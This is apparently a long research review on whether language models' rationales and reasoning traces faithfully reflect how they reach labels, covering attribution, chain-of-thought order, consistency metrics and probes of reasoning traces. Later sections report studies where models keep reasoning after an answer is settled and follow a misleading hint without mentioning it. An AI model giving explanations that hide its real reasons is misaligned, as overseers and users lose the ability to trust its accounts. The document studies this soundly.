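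The classifier concatenates three vectors into z = [h; u; m], where h represents the two sentences, u the annotator, and m the annotator's demographic details. The text-only explainer's prompt includes the classifier's probabilities and a description of the annotator. In the connected version, a small network converts z into extra vectors that precede the explainer's input. Sarumi, Welch and Braun, who ran the study, call this a "prefixed bridge".

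| Measure | Text-only explainer | Prefixed bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Label F1 | 92.3 | 93.9 |
| Exact label match | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| Word overlap with the annotator's explanation | 24.5 | 24.0 |
| Similarity in meaning to the annotator's explanation | 51.0 | 53.4 |

The bridge has a slight advantage in meaning, but the test set had only 50 items, and the researchers did no significance tests. The averages also hide larger differences between annotators. Label F1 was 94.3 with the bridge and 87.9 without it for one annotator, but 92.5 with it and 96.7 without it for another.

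Sarumi and colleagues' labels were much better than those of an earlier classifier without an explainer, which had an F1 of 70.5. They credit the explainers, but the improvement more likely comes from some other change, such as how they trained the classifier or tuned its label thresholds. They froze the classifier's parameters while training the bridge, and the text-only explainer had no connection through which training could change the classifier.

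The measures of explanation quality also measure resemblance to what annotators wrote. The paper calls some of them measures of faithfulness, but none tests whether an explanation matches the classifier's computation. In one of its examples, the first sentence credits a rise in productivity to investment in information technology, and the second credits it to investment in the financial sector. The text-only explainer wrote that the cause was information technology, "not the financial sector", then added "The model probabilities are (0.25, 0.22, 0.55)". This explanation reads like a reason for "contradiction", but if the explainer copied the numbers in the order given in its prompt, the classifier favored "neutral".

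### Asking the model or measuring it

If a model can report which words influenced its prediction, developers may not need attribution. Two studies compared the approaches directly and reached opposite conclusions. Both asked models to list words from the input, because researchers can remove them and check whether the prediction changes.

In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) found that the models' own lists of the words supporting their labels were more faithful than attribution. They tested faithfulness in four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on film reviews and on news articles that might contain signs of forced labor. After a correct classification, they asked the model for the words that supported it. They then masked those words step by step and measured how far the probability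 of the correct answer fell relative to the alternative. Masking the first 5–10% of tokens had the greatest effect when the tokens came from the model's own list.

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, found attribution more faithful than the model's own list of important words. They tested three open models on e-SNLI, on a fact-checking dataset and on short biographies of medical workers. For each item, they masked as many words as human annotators had marked and counted how often the predicted label changed. On e-SNLI, after fine-tuning Llama 3 for the task, masking the words that the model listed changed 22.33% of its labels, fewer than masking random words (28.33%) or the words chosen by Input×Gradient (46.00%).

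Several differences in design could explain the disagreement:

- **The order of masking.** A model's list doesn't rank its words. Brandl and Eberle ranked them by searching for the words whose removal lowered the probability most, so they used the outcome of the test to arrange the model's list. The attribution methods kept their own rankings. When the researchers masked the model's words in random order, the effect was weaker.
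- **Which tokens count.** In Brandl and Eberle's study, attribution often gave its highest scores to formatting tokens, such as the marker that opens a text. Those tokens matter to the network's processing but aren't evidence about a film. Fayyaz and colleagues fixed the number of words to mask in each sentence.
- **Which items count.** Brandl and Eberle kept only correct classifications. Fayyaz and colleagues kept every item, because discarding errors can remove more than half of a dataset.
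- **Fine-tuning.** Before fine-tuning, some of Fayyaz and colleagues' models gave nearly every e-SNLI item the same label. Masking every word of the input changed none of Mistral's labels, so the test couldn't measure anything. Fine-tuning made the labels respond to the input, but it trained the models to classify and not to explain.

The medical biographies are some evidence that fine-tuning is a cause, because the models classified them well even before it. Before fine-tuning, masking the words that Llama 3 listed changed 36.94% of its labels, compared with 28.83% for the best attribution method. After fine-tuning, attribution changed more labels, 18.75% compared with 16.07%. But for Llama 2 and Mistral, attribution changed more labels both before and after, and the dataset has only about 100 items. The order of masking may matter more. Applying the same search to the words with the highest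 attribution scores would show how much of Brandl and Eberle's result depends on that order.

In both studies, the model listed words in response to a later request, so the results apply most directly to explanations requested in a second prompt. Neither study tests a free-text rationale written in the same output as the label.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* does include joint rationales. Hong and Roth asked three models 1,204 questions about Wikipedia passages and collected different kinds of explanation for each answer. A stronger model then tried to predict the original model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without the explanation. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, across the three models.

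| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, by attribution | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential words, by attribution | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Joint rationale, label first | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Joint rationale, rationale first | 18.4 to 24.0 |

The label-first rationale helped much less than an attributed sentence, while the rationale-first text helped most. However, an explanation can do well on this test partly because it contains information that helps answer the next question. In the paper's example of a successful prediction, the model's reasoning mentions that the passage has no information about the office in the new question, which practically gives away the new answer. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2, so most of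 its value evidently came from information about the passage rather than about Llama 3.

### Does coming from the same model make a rationale more faithful?

Some researchers treat joint rationales as "intrinsic" explanations and expect them to be more faithful than post-hoc ones, because the network that writes the explanation also made the decision and so has information that a separate explainer lacks. The 2021 survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* classifies explanations as intrinsic if the model uses them to improve its own predictions.

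A model may not use the information available to it, though. Even a rationale written before the label can justify a decision that the model has already made. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a simple classifier could often predict a model's final answer from its hidden states before the model had written any reasoning.

A fairer test is to replace a model's explanation with one from a different model that gave the same answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with models from five families, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. In one task, a model predicted from a short profile whether a patient had heart disease and explained its prediction. Other models then had to predict its answer for a similar patient. The researchers randomly varied whether the answer or the explanation came first. They measured the share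 of prediction errors that the explanation removed:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain, and A is the predictors' accuracy with or without the explanation.

| Family of the explained model | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
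| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was better than another model's in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so coming from the same model seems to help a little. Another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit without access to the explained model's internals. These explanations mostly convey how a capable model would approach the case.

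Other studies provide evidence of self-knowledge in models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Binder and colleagues (2025) in which models predicted their own behavior better than other models trained on records of that behavior. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a trained model explained itself better than a different, more capable model could explain it.

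Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own behavior. Training improved these predictions substantially, even for prompts from a source not in the training data. But a model might learn to make such predictions without any special access to its own internals, and the researchers don't claim that it has any. Even direct access to a network's internals doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. The researchers also gave an outside predictor three tools for reading a model's activations, and none of them improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behavior, but their output almost never included the claim that one caused the other.

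#### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model's explanations of its own outputs are "outputs like any other". In explainable AI, an explanation is supposed to represent something about the mechanism that produced an output, such as the training data, parameters or activations involved. When a language model "explains" an output, it only predicts more tokens. If it has no access to facts about the mechanism while it does this, its text can't reflect them. Sarkar proposes calling such explanations "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they describe.

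Sarkar applies this to joint rationales too. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may change the answer, but he thinks the explanation is still not grounded in the mechanism.

The argument depends on the "if". While the T5 model writes its explanation for "have fun", it can use the hidden states of the question and the label, which are part of the mechanism that produced the label. The results on self-knowledge suggest that models sometimes make good use of these states, to a limited extent. Sarkar is right that next-token prediction doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation, but it doesn't make one impossible.

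A more basic reply is that a description can be accurate whatever its origin. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's logic, and this definition doesn't depend on who or what wrote the explanation. If a model chose "have fun" because it was the first option, the sentence "the model picked the first option" is true whether it comes from the model, a second model or a lucky guess.

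*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a real case of this kind. A language model can write a sentence and then correctly report its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Later experiments found that the model infers the temperature from the style of its sentence, and that a different model can do this equally well from the same text. The report can therefore be correct without any introspection. Relying on such cues is also risky, because the model's reports followed the style even when the actual setting was different.

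The origin of an explanation therefore affects how likely it is to be accurate but doesn't determine whether it is. An explanation can also be partly accurate. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that a yes-or-no standard of faithfulness may be unrealistic and recommend judging it by degree. By that standard, joint rationales and attribution scores are both judged by how well they match the model's behavior.

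Sarkar recommends that systems preface their explanations with a warning that a language model can't explain its own behavior. The evidence supports a weaker warning, that the explanation may misdescribe the model's behavior and that readers can't tell from the text alone whether it does.

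## Does writing a rationale change the label, and does its position matter?

Asking a model for a rationale can change its label in two ways. The request can do it, because the prompt or the training data now contains explanations. The text of the rationale can also do it, if the model writes that text before the label. Comparing a rationale-first model with one that writes only labels mixes the two effects, but a label-first model makes it possible to separate them:

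A_RF − A_none = (A_LF − A_none) + (A_RF − A_LF)

A is the share of correct labels, and the subscripts stand for rationale-first, label-first and no rationale. Unless the software uses beam search, a rationale written after the label can't affect it, so the first difference on the right comes from the request, the worked examples or the training. The second difference comes from changing the rationale's position. Either difference can be zero even when many labels changed, if as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

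### Chain-of-thought prompting

A few-shot prompt contains several worked examples of a task, followed by a new item for the model to answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds a chain of thought between the input and output of each example. In one example, the input is a question about whether the sentence "Joao Moutinho caught the screen pass in the NFC championship" is plausible. The chain of thought is that Moutinho is a soccer player and the NFC championship is part of American football, so the answer is no. A model that continues this pattern writes its reasoning before each answer.

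The gains were largest in arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM solved 17.9% when it answered directly and 56.9% with a chain of thought. Wei and colleagues found that the method helped only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and often did worse than when they answered directly. An 8-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, for example, fell from 3.2% to 1.6%.

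GSM8K answers are numbers, though, and not labels from a list. The results for tasks with a fixed choice of answers are less uniform. This table gives accuracy without and then with a chain of thought:

| Task | LaMDA 137B | GPT-3 175B | Codex | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (five choices) | 53.6 → 57.9 | 79.5 → 73.5 | 82.3 → 77.9 | 78.1 → 79.9 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 62.4 → 65.4 | 65.9 → 65.4 | 67.1 → 73.2 | 68.6 → 77.8 |
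| Sports (plausible or not) | 59.5 → 85.8 | 69.6 → 82.4 | 71.7 → 98.5 | 80.5 → 95.4 |

On CommonsenseQA, the source of the hamburger question, chain of thought lowered GPT-3's accuracy by 6 points, probably because such questions have few steps to write out. The hamburger question needs one association, between friends and a good time, while the sports question needs two facts and a comparison. GPT-3's accuracy also fell on arithmetic problems with a single operation, from 90.9% to 88.8%. Wei and colleagues warn that on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, a model can easily reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the rationales are correct.

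To find out what caused the gains, the researchers varied what the model wrote. In one version, it wrote only an equation before the answer. In another, it wrote a row of dots, as many as the equation had characters, which gave it extra tokens to compute with but no content. They also had it write the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. If the worked examples helped only by bringing relevant knowledge to bear, this version should have done as well as the normal one. These are the results for LaMDA 137B:

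| What the model wrote | GSM8K | Dates | Sports | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 21.5 | 59.5 | 49.0 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | | | |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 21.3 | 61.6 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 20.9 | 63.0 | 50.2 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 26.8 | 85.8 | 99.6 |

Reasoning after the answer did about as well as no reasoning. On the sports questions, the formula above attributes 3.5 points of the 26.3-point gain to the examples and 22.8 to the position of the reasoning. The 3.5 points may be noise, since reordering the examples changed accuracy by 2 or 3 points. The coin-flip task asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone. LaMDA scored at chance when it answered first and almost perfectly when it could write down the number of flips before answering.

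The equation did help on MAWPS, a collection of easier math problems, where it raised accuracy from 43.2% to 50.1%, compared with 57.9% for a full chain of thought. LaMDA had presumably never learned to use the dots, so that result shows only that extra tokens don't help automatically. The wording of the examples also matters. Coin-flip accuracy fell from 99.6% to 71.4% when a different annotator wrote the chains of thought.

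Wei and colleagues call interpretability "just a side effect" of the method. Their experiments show that the text before an answer can be causally faithful, but they chose most of their tasks because they require several steps.

### Both orders on text tasks

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested both orders on three tasks that depend on reading a text, with 250 test items each. The first was e-SNLI. The second, SYNTH, consists of artificial puzzles such as "Who hangs out with a student?", which require combining two of the listed facts ("Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle"). The third, AdvHotpot, contains questions about several paragraphs, some of them misleading. The table gives accuracy with no rationale, with the label first and with the rationale first.

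| Model | SYNTH | AdvHotpot | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 40.5 / 40.2 / 29.6 | 49.7 / 43.3 / 52.6 | 44.0 / 43.4 / 39.3 |
| GPT-3 | 49.5 / 51.3 / 47.1 | 49.1 / 48.7 / 54.1 | 43.3 / 48.7 / 40.4 |
| InstructGPT | 54.8 / 53.6 / 58.5 | 53.2 / 51.5 / 58.2 | 56.8 / 59.4 / 41.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0 / 81.1 / 86.9 | 77.7 / 77.2 / 82.4 | 69.1 / 69.4 / 75.6 |

On AdvHotpot, all four models did best with the rationale first. On e-SNLI, this order hurt three of them, and InstructGPT scored 17.6 points lower than with the label first. Only text-davinci-002, the strongest model, gained from writing the rationale first on every task. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise, because results varied by several points with the choice of worked examples.

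On SYNTH, asking text-davinci-002 for a rationale clearly changed its labels. Accuracy rose by 9.1 points even with the label first, when the model had not yet written a rationale for that item. It had already read 16 worked examples with explanations, which presumably taught it which facts to combine. Putting the rationale first added another 5.8 points.

Reasoning first may make a model worse because weaker models often give an answer that doesn't match the rationale they just wrote. Ye and Durrett used rules to check whether each SYNTH answer followed from its rationale. With the rationale first, the answer followed in 47.2% of cases for OPT, 64.8% for both GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and 85.2% for text-davinci-002. With the label first, the figures were higher, from 81.2% for OPT to 96.4% for text-davinci-002.

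That higher agreement doesn't mean the decisions were better. InstructGPT's label-first explanations were consistent with its answers 95.2% of the time, but only 51.6% of them were true to the text. When the answer was wrong, the model could still justify it by misstating the facts. Because agreement is easy to achieve when the label comes first, it doesn't show that the stated reason played any part in the choice.

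More recent models still benefit from explanations in the prompt. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, tested four instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, using worked examples that the model had got wrong without help. Adding explanations to the examples often raised accuracy on classification-style tasks, while on math the effect depended more on the model and the source of the explanations. Explanations written by another language model often worked as well as human ones. The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a different example, or even a different dataset. Accuracy was partly robust to this, so some of the benefit seems to come from having explanations at all and some from their content.

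### Quoting evidence before or after the label

Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to support their labels with quotes from a document. These rationales are extractive, so the results may not apply to free-text rationales. But the study covers all three conditions, with 300 items from each of five datasets. The table again gives accuracy with no rationale, label first and rationale first.

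| Dataset | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 89.3 / 89.7 / 86.1 | 89.2 / 88.5 / 87.4 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 84.3 / 87.0 / 83.3 | 82.0 / 83.7 / 84.1 |
| WikiAttack (personal attacks) | 77.7 / 79.0 / 74.3 | 70.3 / 72.8 / 69.0 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 80.9 / 87.0 / 88.8 | 76.7 / 83.9 / 83.1 |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 73.3 / 83.5 / 78.3 | 78.7 / 80.9 / 81.9 |

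Elbakian and Carton report that asking for evidence raised accuracy on Evidence Inference and HealthFC, which have long documents, and made little difference elsewhere. The gains on those two datasets were about as large with the label first (2.2 to 10.2 points) as with the rationale first (3 to 8 points). Since a quote written after the label can't have affected it, most of the improvement probably came from the request for evidence or from the evidence in the worked examples.

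Part of GPT-4's accuracy gain on Evidence Inference may come from excluding items. In the rationale-first condition, it returned no valid quote for 121 of the 300 items, and its 88.8% accuracy is 159 correct labels out of the remaining 179. If the excluded items were harder, leaving them out would raise accuracy without changing any labels. Gemini failed to quote on only one HealthFC item, so its result there doesn't have this problem, but its gain was only 3.2 points.

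GPT-4 scored 3.6 to 5.2 points higher with the label first than with the rationale first on every dataset except Evidence Inference. Elbakian and Carton report that the order effect was significant on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC, and they found no significant effect for Gemini. One possible explanation is that choosing a bad quote first leads the model to the wrong label. On SciFact, with the rationale first, 84% of GPT-4's quoted evidence matched the human annotators' when the label was right, but only 12% when it was wrong. However, a single misreading could have caused both the bad quote and the wrong label.

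### Is a faithful explanation one that leaves the label alone?

Some researchers treat the effect of order as a test of faithfulness. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues gave two models that accept images, Qwen-VL and LLaVA, prompts that differed only in whether the label or the rationale came first. They then calculated how often the two labels agreed:

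consistency = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[label-first label for item i = rationale-first label for item i]

The bracket equals 1 if the labels are the same and 0 if they aren't. One of the datasets, e-SNLI-VE, replaces the first sentence of an inference item with a picture. Each cell in the table lists F1 with the label first, F1 with the rationale first, and consistency. F1 combines the share of a model's uses of a label that are correct with the share of items deserving that label that the model finds.

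| Model and correct label | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL, entailment | 81.7 / 81.3 / 83.9 | 87.1 / 83.4 / 88.2 |
| Qwen-VL, neutral | 54.1 / 55.1 / 70.3 | 73.5 / 71.0 / 86.3 |
| Qwen-VL, contradiction | 52.1 / 79.2 / 58.1 | 88.4 / 87.4 / 93.5 |
| LLaVA, contradiction | 75.6 / 62.4 / 63.5 | 86.4 / 83.5 / 92.4 |

Writing the rationale first improved Qwen-VL's score on contradictions by 27 points and lowered LLaVA's by 13. Formatting errors can't explain Qwen-VL's gain, because they were more common with the rationale first and would have lowered that score, but they may have affected other comparisons. On Winoground, a test of matching captions to pictures, Qwen-VL sometimes wrote a new caption instead of choosing one. Some differences are also based on very few items. On the hard questions in another dataset, A-OKVQA, Qwen-VL scored 80.0% with the rationale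 first and 75.7% with the label first, a difference of three questions out of 70.

Liang and colleagues argue that if an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, the order "should have minimal impact on the predicted answer", and that large differences show that explanations are detached from the decision. This premise seems wrong because the label in the rationale-first order depends on the rationale as well as the input, so a rationale that has any effect should sometimes change the label. For example, LaMDA got 50.2% of coin-flip questions right when it answered first and 99.6% when it wrote the rationale first, so the two sets of yes-or-no answers can agree on at most 50.6% of the items. By the consistency score, these explanations would be among the least faithful, even though writing out the count of flips made the answers right.

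High consistency isn't good evidence of faithfulness either. In one Winoground task, the model had to decide which of two pictures matched a caption. Whether it wrote the label or the explanation first, LLaVA was right about 95% of the time when the correct picture came first and 0.8% of the time when it came second. Its consistency was 94.6% and 98.7%, but it was nearly always choosing the first picture, so an explanation about the picture's content would have left out the reason for the choice. Liang and colleagues call these predictions "stable but consistently biased."

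Fine-tuning raised consistency sharply, but it would have done so regardless of any change in the explanations. The researchers trained each model on 100,000 e-SNLI-VE examples in both orders, with the same correct label and rationale each time. Qwen-VL had written those rationales with the correct label in its prompt. This training pushes both orders towards the same answer. Higher accuracy alone also raises agreement, because two sets of labels that are each 88% correct must agree on at least 76% of the items. The consistency score measures how sensitive the label is to the order, and a low score, if anything, suggests that the rationale's text affects the label when it comes first.

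In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) had two models classify texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The models wrote a label, then quotes from the text, then a free-text explanation. The researchers also swapped the quotes and the explanation, and found no significant difference in the quality of the quotes. The label came first in both orders, so this comparison can't show whether the label's position matters.

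In their main experiment, Banerjee and colleagues asked models to explain their labels either in the language of the text or in English. The instruction came before the model's output, so it could have affected the label. The models often quoted different words as evidence depending on the language requested, but accuracy never differed by more than 1 percentage point.

### Does training on rationales reduce reliance on spurious cues?

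Fine-tuning on rationales can also affect the label by changing the model's parameters. The effect on accuracy can be tiny, as it was for Camburu and colleagues' e-SNLI model, but a model could reach the same accuracy using different features of the input. Some of these features are spurious cues, which correlate with a label without justifying it, like the telltale words in e-SNLI hypotheses. Human rationales explain how the two sentences are related, so one might hope that training on them would make a model rely less on such cues.

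Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested this with six models of 140 to 774 million parameters. They trained each model with and without rationales, putting the label before the rationale because earlier work had found that order more accurate after fine-tuning. They then looked for words statistically associated with a label in the training data. A test item counted as easy if these words pointed to the correct label and hard if they pointed to a wrong one. A model that relies less on these words should do better on hard items and have a smaller performance gap between easy and hard items.

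On e-SNLI, rationales helped some models when training data were scarce. With 1,000 examples, the larger of two GPT-2 models gained 3.6 points on hard items, and its 36.1-point gap shrank by 8.5 points. With more data, rationales often hurt. The smaller of two BART models lost 4.5 points on hard items with 10,000 examples and 2.8 points with 100,000. Larger models within a family generally gained more or lost less. On commonsense questions, where the training data contain far fewer such cues, the results were mixed and mostly within the margin of error.

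Ross and colleagues shuffled the rationales so that they no longer matched their items, which tests whether any extra writing task would have the same effect by keeping the model from fitting the labels too closely. With 1,000 examples, real rationales raised the larger BART model's accuracy on hard items by 2.0 points, while shuffled ones lowered it by 2.5, so the content of the rationales matters, at least for this model.

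Training on explanations can lower accuracy even when the explanations are correct. In ECQA, a question about where to get a dog has one rationale explaining why the answer is a pet store and another explaining why it isn't a park, a rug or any of the other choices. Training on rationales for the right answer raised the larger BART model's accuracy on commonsense questions by 2.2 points, while training on rationales against the wrong answers lowered it by 4.1. Cutting the longer rationales to a similar length didn't remove the loss. Ross and colleagues suggest that rationales may help more when their content is closer to the correct answer.

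The models are small by current standards, and the hard e-SNLI set has only 333 items, so the exact figures matter less than the change in direction. A developer can't assume that a model trained to write good reasons has learned to use them.

### When a reasoning trace comes first

With a reasoning model, the order of the label and the rationale should matter less, because the model writes its reasoning trace before both. It is more useful to compare the same model with and without a trace.

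The effect of writing a rationale depends on the task, as it does with chain-of-thought prompting. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), in which models sorted 1,500 astronomical observations into five classes, reports gains of 7 to 12 percentage points from reasoning for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and a large Qwen3.5 model. But in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), where three smaller models predicted how individual people had answered a survey, reasoning changed accuracy by no more than 2 points and took between 3 and 21 times as long. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) found that reasoning often lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 models that assigned diagnosis codes to German descriptions of tumors, and made them over 100 times slower. Choosing a code largely means recalling the right entry from a long list, and a model that hasn't learned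 the entry probably can't work it out by reasoning.

A trace can also come before the label without deciding it. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that three kinds of model gave before and after writing their reasoning, on multiple-choice tasks including CommonsenseQA. Instruction-tuned models changed their answer in 25% of cases, and models trained with reinforcement learning to reason did so in 24%. Distilled models, which learn by imitating the traces of a stronger reasoning model, changed theirs in 65%. Some of the distilled models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so Wei and colleagues' threshold of 100 billion no longer holds.

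An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the trace was idle, since the model might have considered an alternative and returned to its first choice. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore measured the model's confidence after each step:

cᵢ = P(final answer | prompt, r₁, …, rᵢ)

Here r₁ to rᵢ are the steps so far, and c₀ is the confidence before any reasoning. If the trace only describes a decision already made, confidence should stay nearly flat. It did for instruction-tuned models on most tasks, but it changed more on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For distilled models, confidence rose, often sharply at the last step. Of the two reinforcement-learning models, Qwen3-32B's confidence stayed mostly flat, while QwQ-32B's changed during the trace even when its answer stayed the same. When the reinforcement-learning models changed an answer, they corrected a mistake more often than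 the instruction-tuned models did.

A reasoning trace is causally faithful if it influences the model's answer, but such a trace can still omit the real reason for that answer. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues put a misleading hint in the question, some distilled models wrote traces that led them step by step to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, examined much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. They tried to predict the final answer from the beginning of a trace in three ways:

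- a probe, which is a small classifier that they trained on the model's internal activations
- forced answering, in which they cut the trace short and made the model choose
- a second language model that read the trace so far and reported whether it had indicated an answer

If the probe finds the answer long before the reader can, the trace reads as if the model is still deliberating when it has largely settled. This was common on MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose during a trace. The difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. Even on GPQA's hard questions, then, some of GPT-OSS's reasoning came after the decision.

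Model size affects how early the probe can find the answer, as difficulty does. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, it could generally do so earlier in larger models on MMLU questions, probably because they store more of the relevant knowledge in their parameters. As models improve, more classification tasks may therefore become easy enough that the model settles on a label almost at once. But some of the reasoning in the traces is genuine. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost only in responses where the probe also detected large changes in which answer the model favored.

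Other studies have also found models explaining answers they had already reached. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested nine open models on seven benchmarks and found that the most common mismatch was continuing to reason after the answer had formed. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes frontier models that lean towards "yes" or "no" on a group of questions and then reason in support of that answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model's answers with and without reasoning agree mostly on questions where it already has a strong belief.

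Removing the late part of a trace tests whether it affects the label. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates the point after which the probability of the final answer hardly changes, even if the rest of the trace contains doubts and checks. Stopping there cut up to 55% of the trace with little loss of accuracy. Boppana and colleagues used a similar method to cut up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA.

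It is sometimes desirable for a model to ignore its own chain of thought. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* considers a model that can already answer a question correctly but has a faulty chain of thought in its context. The model can give the right answer, in which case the chain of thought doesn't explain it, or follow the faulty reasoning to a wrong one. Most users would prefer the right answer, even though it makes the chain of thought less faithful.

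For a classifier built on a reasoning model, when the model chooses the label matters more than the order of the label and rationale fields. If the model chooses "have fun" in the first line of its trace, the rest of the trace and the rationale come after the decision, even when the rationale field precedes the label field. If it chooses the label only at the end of the trace, a short rationale written after the label field may still summarize reasoning that the label depended on.

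## Do the label and the rationale depend on the same things inside the model?

When the label comes first, the rationale's text can't affect it, but both could still depend on the same things inside the model. The model could instead have learned to label and to imitate human rationales as two unrelated skills, which its training loss doesn't rule out.

Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for an association between the label and the rationale, meaning that whatever influences one also influences the other. They treat association as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. It is necessary because a model's reasons differ from item to item, and its rationales can reflect them consistently only if those reasons influence the computation that writes the rationale. Without association, a rationale could be right about a particular item only by luck.

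Association isn't enough to show that a rationale explains the label, because one word can influence both outputs for different reasons. Suppose an e-SNLI premise says a man is running and the hypothesis says he is sleeping. A model could choose "contradiction" only because "sleeping" usually goes with that label, then write that a man can't sleep and run at the same time. Removing "sleeping" would change both outputs, so they are associated. But the rationale describes comparing the two sentences, and the model didn't use that comparison to choose the label.

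### Adding noise to the input

T5 first turns each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In the first of their two tests, Wiegreffe and colleagues added random noise drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ² to the embeddings. They added it only at test time, so the model could not learn to handle it. If the label and the rationale withstand noise equally well, the model has what they call robustness equivalence.

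If the label and the rationale are both stable at a given noise level, or both unstable, the result is consistent with an association between them. If only one is stable, the researchers conclude that the two can't be strongly associated. They measured the stability of the labels by accuracy and by how many labels flipped, and the stability of the rationales by their quality score, which is how much reading the rationale improves a label predictor's accuracy.

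Here are the outputs for the hamburger question:

| Noise variance | Label | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | have fun | That having fun is people's only aim |
| 10 | have fun | "eating a hamburger with friends is fun" |
| 15 | have fun | Nearly the first rationale again, with the hamburger and friends added |
| 20 | Fragments of the question | "a hamburger is a hamburger" |
| 25 | None | Part of a sentence, then a row of quotation marks |
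| 30 | None | "a indigestion:" over and over |
| 35 | None | Punctuation marks |

CoS-E 1.0 as a whole follows the same pattern. Label accuracy fell most between variances of 15 and 20, and rationale quality was lowest at 20. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that both outputs are stable up to 15 and unstable from 20, and they draw similar conclusions for e-SNLI and CoS-E 1.11.

The quality score rises again at higher noise levels. The researchers think this happens because the label predictor stops using a rationale once it is garbled enough and relies on the question alone. For example, the rationale at a variance of 30 still contains the word "indigestion", which points to a wrong choice, but at 35 it is just punctuation and favors no choice. The researchers therefore count every rationale past the noise level with the lowest score as unstable, even though its score is higher.

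### Removing the words that matter

The second test, feature importance agreement, is about whether the same input tokens matter for both outputs. It uses saliency scores like those described earlier, but with a separate score for each token of the output. Let a(xᵢ; l_k) be the saliency of input token i for l_k, the model's score for the k-th output token. Every output token belongs either to the label (L) or to the rationale (R), so the total importance of an input token splits into two parts:

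a(xᵢ) = Σ_{k in L} a(xᵢ; l_k) + Σ_{k in R} a(xᵢ; l_k)

Each word of the hamburger question thus gets one score for its influence on "have fun" and another for its influence on the explanation.

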